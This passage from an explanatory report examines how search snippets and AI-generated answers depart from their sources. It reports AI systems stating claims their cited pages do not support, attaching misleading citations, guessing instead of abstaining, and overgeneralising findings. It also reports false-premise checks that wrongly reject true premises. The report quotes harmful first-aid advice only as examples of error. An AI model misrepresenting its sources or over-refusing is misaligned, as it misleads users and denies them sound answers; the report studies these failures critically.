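The researchers then wrote their own measure, ExtEval, which reached 0.54. It looks for pronouns whose referent has changed or disappeared and for linking words such as "but" whose neighbouring sentence is missing. It also compares the emotional tone of the summary and the article. Of the 32 coreferences it flagged as incorrect, 28 were, but it missed more than half of those the annotators had marked. Its correlation with the "misleading" label was only 0.04. Detecting that "it" has no antecedent doesn't require understanding the article, but recognising a biased selection requires judging which of the omitted facts matter.

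### Google's featured snippets

A featured snippet is an excerpt that Google automatically copies from a web page and displays before the link to that page, usually at the top of the results. In October 2021, a Twitter user reported the snippet for the search "had a seizure, now what?" According to PhoneArena's *10-year old girl might have died had she followed Alexa's recommendation*, an article mainly about a similar failure by Amazon's voice assistant, the snippet's advice was to hold the person down, put something in their mouth and give mouth-to-mouth breathing during the seizure. The source page listed all of these as things not to do, but Google had copied the list without the words "do not".

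The snippet still contained one clue to the error, a bracketed note that putting something in the mouth could injure the teeth or jaw. PhoneArena adds that The Verge, a technology news site, confirmed the report, and that the snippet was gone a few months later.

Omissions can also be harder to notice. Birkun and Gautam (2023), in *Dr. Google's Advice on First Aid*, ran ten searches about emergencies such as choking and severe bleeding. They collected 27 relevant excerpts from featured snippets and from the similar answers under Google's heading "People also ask", then checked the excerpts and the full source articles against international first-aid guidelines. For seizures, five of the six source articles fully stated the warning not to force anything between the person's teeth, but only one of the six excerpts did. All six articles covered when to call the emergency services, and none of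 the excerpts did.

The sample is small, but the comparison shows whether missing information was absent from the source or only left out of the excerpt. Only three of the 27 excerpts explicitly told readers to call an ambulance, and all three gave the number 911. The researchers had set their search region to the United Kingdom, where the number is 999. The instruction was correct only for the source page's American readers, a condition few writers would think to state.

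Fact-checking sites are especially vulnerable because they have to print a claim to reject it. *Google Search is vandalising the internet* (2025), by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, reports errors in the short descriptions under ordinary search results, which Google also excerpts from the page. Full Fact had written about a London rally whose organiser wrongly said that police had estimated a crowd of three million. The police estimate was between 110,000 and 150,000. Google's description used text from deep within the article, which made the rally seem to be about the Iraq war and to have drawn more than a million people.

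In a small survey of its recent articles, Full Fact found that in 10–15% of searches, the description suggested the opposite of the article's conclusion. Full Fact gives no sample size and was complaining about the treatment of its own work, so the figure is only a rough guide. It labels each claim and its verdict separately in ClaimReview, a data format that Google's search no longer supports. These labels let software tell a rejected claim from an accepted one without interpreting the prose. The leaflet's sentence about alcohol has no such label.

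### Questions with a false premise

A true quotation can also mislead because of the question it appears to answer. In a 2022 blog post, Google gave the example of the search "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln", for which its snippet highlighted the correct date of Lincoln's death. *'Data Void': Google Search To Stop Giving Answers To Silly Questions* (Hern, 2022) reports that the service would respond with "1865". The question assumes that the cartoon dog killed Lincoln, and a reply that gives only a date seems to accept this.

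Gizmodo's *Google Realizes It Needs to Do More to Fight Misinformation in Searches* reports that the search "can I remove a tick with my teeth?" produced official advice to "pull upward with steady, even pressure", which was meant for people using tweezers. Similarly, someone might ask about Pellorin, "How many tablets should a child take?" and receive "one or two tablets every six hours". The words are accurate and concern the right medicine, but children should not take it.

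A quotation about the wrong subject can also mislead, because readers assume it fits their question. PhoneArena mentions a search for orthostatic hypertension, a rise in blood pressure on standing up, that returned information about orthostatic hypotension, a fall. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a program that replaced unsupported claims in generated answers with sentences from the source. In one case, it replaced a claim about ambiance with a sentence about the menu. Overall, deleting unsupported claims left fewer hallucinations than letting the program replace them, by 1.4 to 7.5 percentage points depending on which of three language models judged the answers.

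An extractive system can correct a false premise only if some source contradicts it. The leaflet rules out Pellorin for children, so a system could quote "Can children take Pellorin? No." But an encyclopedia article on Lincoln is unlikely to include a statement that Snoopy didn't kill him, so the system's best option there is abstention, or giving no answer. Google said it had trained its software to detect false premises and now showed 40% fewer snippets in such cases, which suggests that many remained. In the same post, Google announced a second check, which compares a snippet's highlighted words with other high-quality pages. That check can catch a wrong date, but it would confirm "1865" because reliable pages agree that Lincoln died that year.

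A model that checks for false premises can also reject true ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labelled 100 real questions that people had asked chatbots and found a false presupposition in about 13%. They also asked language models to judge presuppositions as true or false. Gemini 3 Flash, with web search, rejected 93.7% of the false ones in a set built from a database of facts, but it accepted only 76.3% of the true ones. On presuppositions about cancer, it rejected 96% of the false ones and accepted only 31% of the true ones.

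Suppose that the better of those two results held for everyday questions, each with one presupposition. Out of 100 questions, the check would catch about 12 of the 13 false premises and wrongly reject about 21 of the 87 true ones. A search engine that withheld its answer whenever the check failed would lose more good answers than bad ones. Wang and colleagues make a related calculation with scores from 1 to 5 for complete replies. If V_F is a method's average score on questions with a false presupposition and V_T its average on the rest, its expected score is

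0.13 V_F + 0.87 V_T.

By this measure, asking the model to answer directly, with no special instruction about premises, scored higher than every method designed to catch false premises. But the formula gives needless corrections and unchallenged falsehoods equal weight. For a question about a child's dose, most people would accept several needless corrections to avoid one dangerous answer. The researchers also point out that false presuppositions may be more common in fields such as medicine and law, where the people asking know less.

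Unlike an extractive system, a generative one can correct a false premise in its own words, even without a source that denies it, but models often fail to do so. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) put about 13,000 claims to six models, wording each claim in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence that the claim was true. Even when the models reasoned step by step, they failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims. For the most insistent wording, the range was 37% to 70%. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

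### Bad and outdated sources

A copied answer can keep its full context and still be wrong because the source is wrong, as in the earlier example of a misprinted leaflet. In May 2024, Google's AI answers advised people to eat rocks, based directly or indirectly on an article in the satirical newspaper The Onion. One Foot Tsunami's *Warning* (2024) notes that ordinary Google results apparently displayed the same nonsense, though with the source more clearly visible. Copying would not have prevented this error, but a reader who recognised the newspaper's name could have caught it.

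Google's policy is that featured snippets on medical, scientific and other matters of public interest should not contradict expert consensus, and it relies partly on user reports to enforce this. Birkun and Gautam found harmful first-aid advice in some of the source articles, and 18 of their 27 excerpts contained instructions that contradicted the guidelines or were unsuitable for an untrained person. One instruction was to treat chest pain with home remedies such as baking soda. Checking such an excerpt against its source would only confirm that Google had copied it correctly.

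Outdated sources are harder to notice because the text was once right. If Pellorin's manufacturer reduced the daily limit from six tablets to four, a system that still stored the old leaflet would copy "six tablets" exactly. The source would look official, and nothing in the quotation would show that it was out of date. An extractive system with an old enough copy of Wikipedia might well also have given the same outdated restaurant count as Xu and colleagues' generative model, supported by a genuine quotation.

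### What wider excerpts can fix

One defense of extraction is that most of these excerpts were too short, and in many cases a little more text would have been enough. One more line would restore "do not" to the seizure advice, and the sentences after the claim about the Busby sisters correct it. In the leaflet, the sentence before "It is safe for pregnant women" names Tamorel, and the one before that rules out Pellorin. The good results from copying an article's first three sentences also suggest that unbroken text is safer than scattered sentences, although part of that advantage comes from starting at the beginning.

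It is hard to say how long an excerpt should be, because the missing context can be any distance from the quoted text. The restriction for people over 75 is on a different page of the leaflet from the dose. A notice withdrawing the medicine from sale would be in another document. A longer excerpt can correct a biased selection if the balancing fact is nearby, as with the dummy tablet, but not if that fact appears only in a different study.

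Displaying the whole document would not fix every error. The article on Lincoln would still not mention Snoopy, and the old leaflet would still contain the old limit. Whole articles are also incomplete. Birkun and Gautam found that, depending on the emergency, the average first-aid instruction appeared in full in 17% to 48% of the source articles and 0% to 20% of the excerpts.

A longer excerpt also takes longer to read, and the person helping someone through a seizure may read only the first lines. The alternative is to keep the excerpt short and insert the missing words. Zhang, Wan and Bansal tried this with a program that replaced a misleading word such as "he" with the name it had stood for in the article. The program repaired 16 of 28 incorrect coreferences. For the leaflet, a good repair would be "[Tamorel] is safe for pregnant women". But the bracketed word is an editorial addition,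 so the guarantee of word-for-word copying doesn't cover it. If the program inserted "[Pellorin]" instead, the unclear quotation would become false.

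## How generated answers depart from their sources

A generative system can replace an unclear "it" with the right name, but it can also write the wrong one, because nothing requires its words to match the source. The table shows seven ways a generated answer about Pellorin could depart from the leaflet, and whether a copied answer could mislead a reader in the same way. In the last row's example, the manufacturer has reduced the daily limit from six tablets to four, and the system has retrieved both the old leaflet and the new one.

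| Departure | Generated answer | Can copying do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a gap from memory | "If you miss a dose, take it as soon as you remember." | No, unless the system copies from another medicine's leaflet |
| Changing a name, number or negation | "Do not take more than eight tablets in 24 hours." | Not inside a copied stretch, though a cut can remove "not" |
| Being more specific | "For people over 75, a doctor may prescribe one tablet each morning." | No, because the leaflet has only "a day" |
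| Being more general | "Pellorin eases pain within an hour." | Only if the source itself generalises |
| Dropping a condition | "You can take two tablets every six hours." | Yes, by copying the dose without the daily limit |
| Joining separate statements | "If you have kidney disease, take Tamorel instead." | Yes, by placing two quotations side by side |
| Smoothing over disagreement | "The daily limit is six tablets." | Yes, by copying only the old leaflet |

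The advice about missed doses appears in the leaflets of many medicines, so a model trained on them is likely to produce it. The Pellorin leaflet doesn't mention missed doses, so it contains nothing that would make the model write something else. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above many search results. A parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head. The overview's advice included keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages said to do.

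A claim from memory can also be correct. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports an analysis of 4,326 Google searches by the start-up Oumi for the New York Times. The share of correct overviews rose from 85% with Google's Gemini 2 model to 91% with Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not confirm also rose, from 37% to 56%. Google says the study has "serious holes". Greater reliance on memory could explain the rise in unconfirmed answers, but so could links to less suitable pages.

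A generated answer may change a number, name or negation by altering only one or two tokens. The rest of the sentence still matches the source, so a reader who scans the leaflet for "tablets in 24 hours" will find the phrase and may not notice that the number is different.

The answer that drops a condition is dangerous because two tablets every six hours makes eight a day, two more than the old leaflet allows. Agnoli and colleagues' results suggest that AI Overviews often leave out important information. The study used questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations for which physicians had listed what a good reply should contain. GPT-4.1 gave the overviews 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness, which covers key steps, caveats and warning signs. Some of the shortfall comes from brevity, since the overviews averaged 283 words, too few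 to include everything a physician might want.

Both halves of the advice about Tamorel come from the leaflet, but the leaflet names Tamorel as a substitute only in pregnancy. An extractive system could give the same bad advice by copying "Do not take this medicine if you have: […] kidney disease" and then "Doctors usually prescribe Tamorel instead."

Copying has an advantage when sources disagree. If leaflets give different daily limits, a system that displays a sentence from each one reveals the conflict even if it has not detected it. A generative system has to detect the conflict and then include it in its answer.

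### How often AI Overviews depart from the pages they cite

Google has said that AI Overviews generally don't hallucinate in the way other language models might, because they draw on retrieved web pages. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) tested this with 55,393 searches run between 13 March and 21 April 2026. The searches came from Google's lists of trending queries in 19 categories, and about half were on sport. An overview appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest, or 7,583 searches (13.7%) in all.

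The researchers saved each overview along with the text of the pages it cited. They then had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into single-fact claims, about 13 per overview. The same model compared each claim with the full text of every page cited anywhere in the overview and assigned the claim one of five labels. It labeled 98,020 claims in total.

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims | Example |
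|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader or less exact terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. (a page gave that time for 2025) |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* is from 2024 (another page has 2023) |
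| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the source describes a loop around it without entering orbit) |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS (the pages name other sellers) |

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery count Ambiguous, Incorrect and Omitted claims as unsupported, for a total of 11.0%. An Omitted claim is one that appears in the overview but not in the cited pages, like the advice about missed doses. Omitted claims were 2.6 times as common as claims that a cited page contradicted. The audit checked only what the overviews contained, so it could not detect conditions they had dropped.

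The "Vague" label also covers some claims that are more specific than their source. For example, the audit counts a claim about when the 2026 Oscars ceremony will end as supported by a page about the 2025 Oscars, which does not entail it. If support required strict entailment, the Vague claims would also be unsupported, and the unsupported total would be 15.4%.

Two people checked both stages of the automatic judging. For the splitting stage, they read 100 overviews and the 1,379 claims that Grok had extracted from them. They found fault with only 24 of the claims, but they also found 273 facts that Grok had missed. For the verdicts, they each independently relabelled the same 100 claims, 20 from each category. They agreed almost perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). After they settled their differences, their labels matched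 Grok's on 98 of the 100 claims. On the other two, one Clear and one Vague, Grok had been too generous.

This is good evidence that the claims marked as unsupported were missing from the text Grok had, or conflicted with it. The evidence is weaker for the claims marked Clear, which make up most of the total. One error in 20 is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from under 1% to about 25%. Some of those errors would not matter, since a claim that should have been marked Vague still counts as supported.

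Other features of the method probably made the overviews look worse than they were. The researchers did not collect pages from YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar sites, which made up about 14% of the citations, so a claim taken from a video would appear unsupported. If every unsupported claim in an overview that cited such a site were supported there, the overall rate of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Weather pages had also changed by the time the researchers saved them, which is the main reason only 48.2% of claims in the climate category had support.

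Unsupported claims were concentrated in some of the overviews. If every claim had the same 11% chance of being unsupported, an overview with 13 claims would be fully supported about 22% of the time. In fact, 41.9% of the overviews were fully supported, while 205 (2.7%) had support for fewer than half their claims. When the same search produced an overview on two different days, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of cases, so a user who looks for an error that someone else reported may not find it.

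Better sources would probably not solve the problem. The overviews cited sites that averaged 0.732 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.611 for the ordinary results on the first page. But Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that the quality of the sources was largely independent of how faithfully the claims reflected them. This fits the table at the start of this section, since most of the departures listed there could happen as easily with an excellent leaflet as with a poor one.

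Agnoli and colleagues found much less support when they tested AI Overviews on 3,611 health questions in September 2026. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that carried a citation, whereas Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found support for 94.8% of health claims. Several differences in method push the results apart:

- The HealthBench questions were long and often complicated, with a median of 31 words. The earlier audit used trending searches, and only 74 of its overviews were in the health category.
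- Agnoli and colleagues compared each statement with the pages cited for it. In the earlier audit, support from any page cited in the overview was enough.
- The instructions for splitting overviews into claims told Grok to leave out advice and recommendations. It would therefore have been likely to skip the instruction to keep the child awake.

Agnoli and colleagues' estimate also depends on a less reliable evaluation method, a classifier called HallOumi that agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the humans found support that HallOumi had missed. The 56.7% figure includes a correction for its errors. The two studies don't show how much of the gap comes from each difference, but the lower figure is more relevant to someone with a detailed medical question.

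They also found that the accuracy of an overview, judged by the physicians' criteria, was unrelated to how well its sources supported it.

### Guessing instead of abstaining

When the retrieved passages do not contain the answer, a system that relies only on its sources should decline to answer. Older models rarely did so without special training. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva, 2024) tested a version of T5, the text-generating model mentioned earlier, on passages designed to prompt an unsupported answer. Each passage discussed the question and then mentioned the correct answer without connecting the two. For a question about who played King Joffrey in *Game of Thrones*, such a passage might praise the performance and then describe Jack Gleeson walking through Dublin.

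The model abstained on 0.4% of these questions, gave an answer that was nowhere in the passage on 26.5%, and copied words from the passage, usually the correct name, on the remaining 73.1%. "Jack Gleeson" is the right answer, but a reader who checked the passage would find nothing to show that he played Joffrey. The model's memory also influenced what it copied. Replacing the correct name with a false one reduced how often the model copied the name in that position from 70.7% to 60.2% of cases, and raised the share of answers not found in the passage from 26.5% to 35.8%.

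Training could fix this, but only if the examples included passages that were on the right subject but lacked the answer. After training on questions paired with random passages, the model abstained on 98.0% of questions with random passages, but on only 1.1% of those where the passage was on the right subject but lacked the answer. It had apparently learned to recognise when a passage was off the subject, but not when the answer was missing. When the researchers added unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, whose passages are on the right subject, the 1.1% rose to 99.9%. ChatGPT had written the test passages, which may have made them easier to recognise than real search results.

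Current models differ widely in how often they guess. AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions on many topics and supplies no sources, so the model has to answer from memory or decline. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers ÷ all questions that the model did not answer correctly.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The following month, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

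Each rate covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed on 11% of the other 42%, which comes to about five wrong answers per 100 questions. A model that answers more questions correctly does not necessarily guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest rate of these six models, though only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly. Carbon also answered more questions correctly than Argon but guessed more.

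The test supplies no sources, so it can't show how often any of these models would invent advice about missed doses when given the Pellorin leaflet. A model that tends to guess on the test probably also guesses to some extent when it has a source, but its instructions matter too, as Lai and Huang's experiment with GPT-5.1 showed.

### Claims broader than the evidence

The leaflet reports that pain eased within an hour for 80 of the 100 people who took Pellorin in a trial. "Pellorin eases pain within an hour" turns this result into a general claim about the drug and omits the 20 people whose pain did not ease in that time. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for this kind of change in almost 5,000 summaries of scientific work, written by ten leading models. The highest rate of inaccurate conclusions was 73%,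 according to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*.

Peters and Chin-Yee also found that the models' summaries were more likely than human-written ones to contain broad generalisations, with an odds ratio of 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). An odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities, so the paper's phrase "nearly five times more likely" overstates the difference. If 10% of the human-written summaries had contained a broad generalisation, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 35% of the models' summaries did, which is still a large difference but three and a half times the human rate, not five.

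Peters told Healthcare in Europe that the study found summaries to be less reliable when ChatGPT was asked to avoid inaccuracies, though people may expect the opposite. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones. PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies* notes that the researchers tried only a few types of prompt and used mostly medical texts, and that experts wrote the human summaries, which may not resemble those written for the public. The models are now old, but given the trend Peters and Chin-Yee found, it would be unwise to assume that later ones have solved the problem.

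Quotation prevents a system from turning "80 of the 100 people" into "people", but it can't narrow a claim that was already too broad. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) points out that scientists often write generics, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which describe a whole category without indicating how many members they apply to. Laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such sentences differently, so an exact quotation from a research paper could leave a patient with a stronger belief than its author intended.

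GDP.pdf, a more recent test by the company Surge AI, gives some idea of how well current models handle long documents. Models answer professional questions from 100 PDFs, which total 4,592 pages and include tables, footnotes and exclusions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, met all the experts' criteria on 33.2% of tasks, while Claude Fable 5.1 did so on 26.2%.

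This standard is strict, since a model with a 91% chance of meeting each of 12 criteria, independently, would meet all of them only about a third of the time. A failure could also be a mistake in reasoning or a misread chart, so the scores don't measure how often models overgeneralise. But they suggest that a long answer from a current model will often have at least one fault that an expert would notice.

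### What rewriting repairs

A generative system can also repair many of the misleading quotations in the previous section by adding a few words. "It is safe for pregnant women" becomes "Tamorel is safe for pregnant women, but do not take Pellorin." The system can restore the missing "Do not" to the fragment about kidney disease. An 80-year-old who asks about the dose can read the restriction for people over 75 and the exception a doctor may make in one sentence, even though the normal dose is on a different page.

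Some questions have no answer in the source that a system could copy. Suppose someone has taken four Pellorin tablets in the past 24 hours and asks how many more they can take now. A good answer under the old leaflet is "Two at most, and only if your last dose was at least six hours ago." The leaflet contains the limit and the interval, but an extractive answer would leave a person who may be in pain to do the subtraction.

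Current models can do the simplest of these repairs very reliably. When Grok split the AI Overviews into claims, it had to replace words such as "it" with the names they stood for. Of the 1,379 claims the annotators checked, 12 were still too unclear to stand alone, and none stated anything that the overview did not support. The program that Zhang, Wan and Bansal built in 2022 was much less reliable, although it worked on summaries that were already misleading. Grok restated one short text at a time, which is easier than writing an overview. To write one, Google's model typically combines eight web pages and has to decide what to leave out.

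## What a citation on a generated answer shows

Google's AI Overviews and most assistants attach links or numbered markers to the text they generate. These citations give the reader a page to check, but the page may not support the sentence, and the model may not have used the page when it wrote the sentence.

### Precision and coverage

Researchers score citations with two measures:

citation precision = citations that support at least one claim in their sentence ÷ all citations

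citation coverage = sentences whose citations support every claim in them ÷ all sentences

Many papers call coverage "citation recall". The two scores can differ widely, as in this invented answer about Pellorin, which cites both pages of the leaflet.

| Sentence in the answer | Pages cited | Cited pages that support a claim | Full support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one or two tablets every six hours, with food. | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | Yes |
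| Do not take Pellorin if you have kidney disease, because it reduces blood flow to the kidneys. | 1 | 1 | No, page 1 gives no reason |
| Do not take it during pregnancy or while breastfeeding. | 1 and 2 | 2 | No, neither page mentions breastfeeding |
| If you miss a dose, take it as soon as you remember. | None | None | No |

Four of the five citations support something in their sentence, so precision is 80%. Only one of the four sentences has full support, so coverage is 25%. If the system dropped the third sentence's useless citation to page 1, precision would rise to 100% and coverage would stay at 25%. A system can therefore raise its precision by citing less.

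Readers notice precision more easily than coverage because they can click each citation. A reader who opens page 1 and finds "kidney disease" under "Do not take" will probably be satisfied. To notice the poor coverage, the same reader would have to split the sentence into two claims and read the whole page to confirm that it never mentions blood flow. The sentence about missed doses has no citation to click.

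Liu, Zhang and Liang found a similar gap in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). Although 74.5% of citations supported their sentence, only 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations.

Some measures leave out uncited sentences, including the 56.7% support rate that Agnoli and colleagues estimated for health overviews. In those overviews, 20.8% of all statements made factual claims without a citation. The supported share falls to about 40% if those statements are counted as unsupported and statements whose cited pages the researchers could not fully check are excluded. Overviews with no citations at all were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%). The difference was smaller among short, single questions, so question length explains part of it.

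### Support without influence

A page can support a sentence that the model wrote without using the page. Agnoli and colleagues found a hint of this in the overviews they studied. Those that cited nothing earned 40.4% of the physicians' points for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations earned 39.2%. Google's model may have relied mainly on what it learned in training, or the system may have looked for citations after writing the answer. The pages may also have been too outdated or unreliable to improve the answers. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

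*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for a good citation. The model must have retrieved the document, and the document must both support the statement and have causally influenced it. The paper calls a citation that meets all three "faithful", a different property from an answer's faithfulness to its source. Most citation tests check only for support.

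Their example is a question about the capital of Germany. One retrieved document contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and another is about Berlin's nightlife. A model might cite the first document because it took the answer from there, or because it already had the answer from training and picked a document that agreed. The citation would look the same in both cases. If the model cites the nightlife document, it has probably matched only the word "Berlin".

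Whether the cited document influenced the answer hardly matters to someone checking a single claim, because the document supports the claim either way. It matters more when sources change. If Pellorin's manufacturer cut the daily limit from six tablets to four, a model that took the limit from the leaflet would give the new number, while one that relied on memory would still write "six" and might cite the new leaflet for it. Testing citations before the change could not have distinguished the two models, because the leaflet still supported "six" then.

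Wallat and colleagues tested for this with Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from documents. They had it answer questions from five retrieved passages, then took a short phrase that had carried a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage and ran the question again. The model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when that passage was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12% when it was random. According to the paper's summary, up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but the experiment measured how often planted text attracted a citation, not how many ordinary citations had no influence on the answer.

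*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

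Citations moved like this for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of the cited sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, or about one in eight across the three. On a fourth set, based on other web pages, the rate was 2.9%. The control rate was essentially zero, because removing the planted words restored the original input. These rates are much lower than Command R+'s 57%, but the model, the length of the planted text and the counting method all differed.

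Both experiments are good evidence that shared wording can lead a model to cite a passage. They are weaker evidence that the answer came from memory, since a model could read the article about Ledger, use it, and still cite the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite one that now contains the words of its answer. They did not check by hand how often this explanation applies.

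They also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same model, using training that rewarded correct final answers. None was less prone to move its citations, and one was slightly more prone on the web-page questions. The test would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points or more. The result makes sense because an agent that answered correctly but cited the wrong passage would still have earned the full reward. However, the agents had to use passages chosen for them, so they might cite differently when they run their own searches.

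### Citing afterwards and quoting first

In post-hoc citation, the system writes the answer and then looks for sources to attach. In quote-first generation, it selects the source text and then writes from that text alone.

| Step | Post-hoc citation | Quote-first generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model writes an answer, with or without retrieved passages in its input | The system selects the pieces of the retrieved passages that bear on the question |
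| 2 | A program splits the answer into statements | The system removes all other source text from the model's input |
| 3 | The program scores each statement against the available passages | The model writes each sentence from one or more of the selected pieces |
| 4 | The program attaches the best-scoring passage | The system cites the pieces behind each sentence |

A third method falls between these two. The model reads the retrieved passages and generates the citation markers along with the words, as Qwen did in Khan and Bhuyan's test. The cited passage was at least in the model's input, but the model picks the marker the same way it picks any other token.

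Matching sources to a statement after it is written tends to find shared keywords. Suppose a model wrongly writes from memory, "Pellorin is safe for pregnant women." A simple program might count how many of those six words appear in each sentence of the leaflet. "It is safe for pregnant women", which is about Tamorel, contains five of them, while "Do not take Pellorin during pregnancy" contains one. The program would pick the sentence about Tamorel, so the false statement would link to a page that contradicts it.

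One retrieved passage will always score highest, even if none supports the statement. A false statement that the model produces from memory is also usually on the right subject, so it shares names and technical terms with the retrieved passages. Whether a passage supports the statement may depend on one "not" or one number, which has little effect on the score. The developer can set a minimum score, but *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the right threshold is hard to find. A threshold low enough to accept accurate paraphrases could easily accept a false statement that matches a passage on five words out of six.

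Quote-first generation avoids this search because the system chooses the source text before writing the sentence. The chosen text could still be misleading, like the list of conditions without "Do not". The model could also add a reason it learned in training to a sentence that otherwise follows its source, because the method only restricts the text the model can read.

### The CiteTrace study

The most detailed recent evidence on assistants' citations comes from CiteTrace, a dataset that Seo, Jeong and colleagues present in *Verified Misguidance* (2026). They built it from 11,200 real questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, taking 400 from each of 28 communities on subjects from medicine and law to bicycles. They chose communities where good answers need expertise, the questions involve real decisions, and companies have an interest in the answer.

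Between 26 March and 9 April 2026, the researchers put every question to ten models with web search, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. The prompt asked for an accurate, comprehensive answer and gave no instructions about citations. The models produced 112,000 responses with about 1.27 million citations. The researchers then tried to download every cited page. After dropping failed downloads and unusable text, they had 761,495 citations to judge.

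GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, compared the text attached to each citation with the cited page and assigned one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The page contains the main claim | 61.2% |
| Amplified | The page makes a weaker or narrower claim | 7.1% |
| Contradicted | The page argues the opposite | 1.1% |
| Misattributed | The page has related content but does not make this claim in this context | 6.1% |
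| Fabricated | The main claim is not on the page | 24.5% |

The paper's summary reports that 30.6% of citations "distort their sources". This figure combines the Misattributed and Fabricated citations, most of which are attached to claims that GPT-4o mini could not find on the page. Adding the Amplified and Contradicted citations, which better fit the ordinary meaning of "distort", would bring the total to 38.8%.

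GPT-4o mini's verdicts matched the majority view of three human annotators on 181 of 200 sampled citations. However, one of the paper's examples suggests that some "fabricated" claims are valid inferences. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The verdict was Fabricated because the figure isn't on the page. But the page estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which gives a survival rate of 99.4%. GPT-5's comment that death is a "trivially narrow" standard did not come from the page.

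A more serious problem with the comparison between companies is that the researchers judged a different kind of text for Anthropic. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they used the two sentences before each citation marker. For Anthropic, they used a field called "cited_text", which in Anthropic's interface holds an excerpt from the cited page, not a sentence from Claude's answer. GPT-4o mini may therefore have been comparing pages with excerpts from those same pages. In one published example, the sentence attributed to Claude Haiku 4.5 is almost identical to one on a fitness company's blog. This could explain why Anthropic's failure rate was only 12.9%, while the other companies' rates ranged from 28.2% to 43.8%. Without Anthropic's models, the overall failure rate would be 35.6%.

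Seo and colleagues also judged whether each source was suitable. They sorted the cited pages into ten subjects and six types of publisher, and scored each combination from 1 to 5. A blog about medicine scores 1, while a forum about programming scores 5 because programmers' forums are often the best source. Panels of experts scored the combinations separately and largely agreed. Of all citations, 27.1% scored 1 or 2, which counts as unsuitable. The rate was 38.3% for medical, legal and financial pages and 21.1% for the rest.

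This score depends on the kind of page, not its content, so a careful doctor's blog fails and an outdated page from a health agency passes. Forums and blogs blocked the researchers' downloads more often than most other sites, so the true share of unsuitable sources is probably higher.

A cited page can be a suitable source without matching the text, and vice versa. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of unsuitable sources (8.0%), but 42.3% of its citations failed on fidelity, the match between text and page. Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro had more unsuitable sources (31.5%) but fewer fidelity failures (18.0%). A reader who recognises a trustworthy publisher in a link still knows little about whether the page contains the claim.

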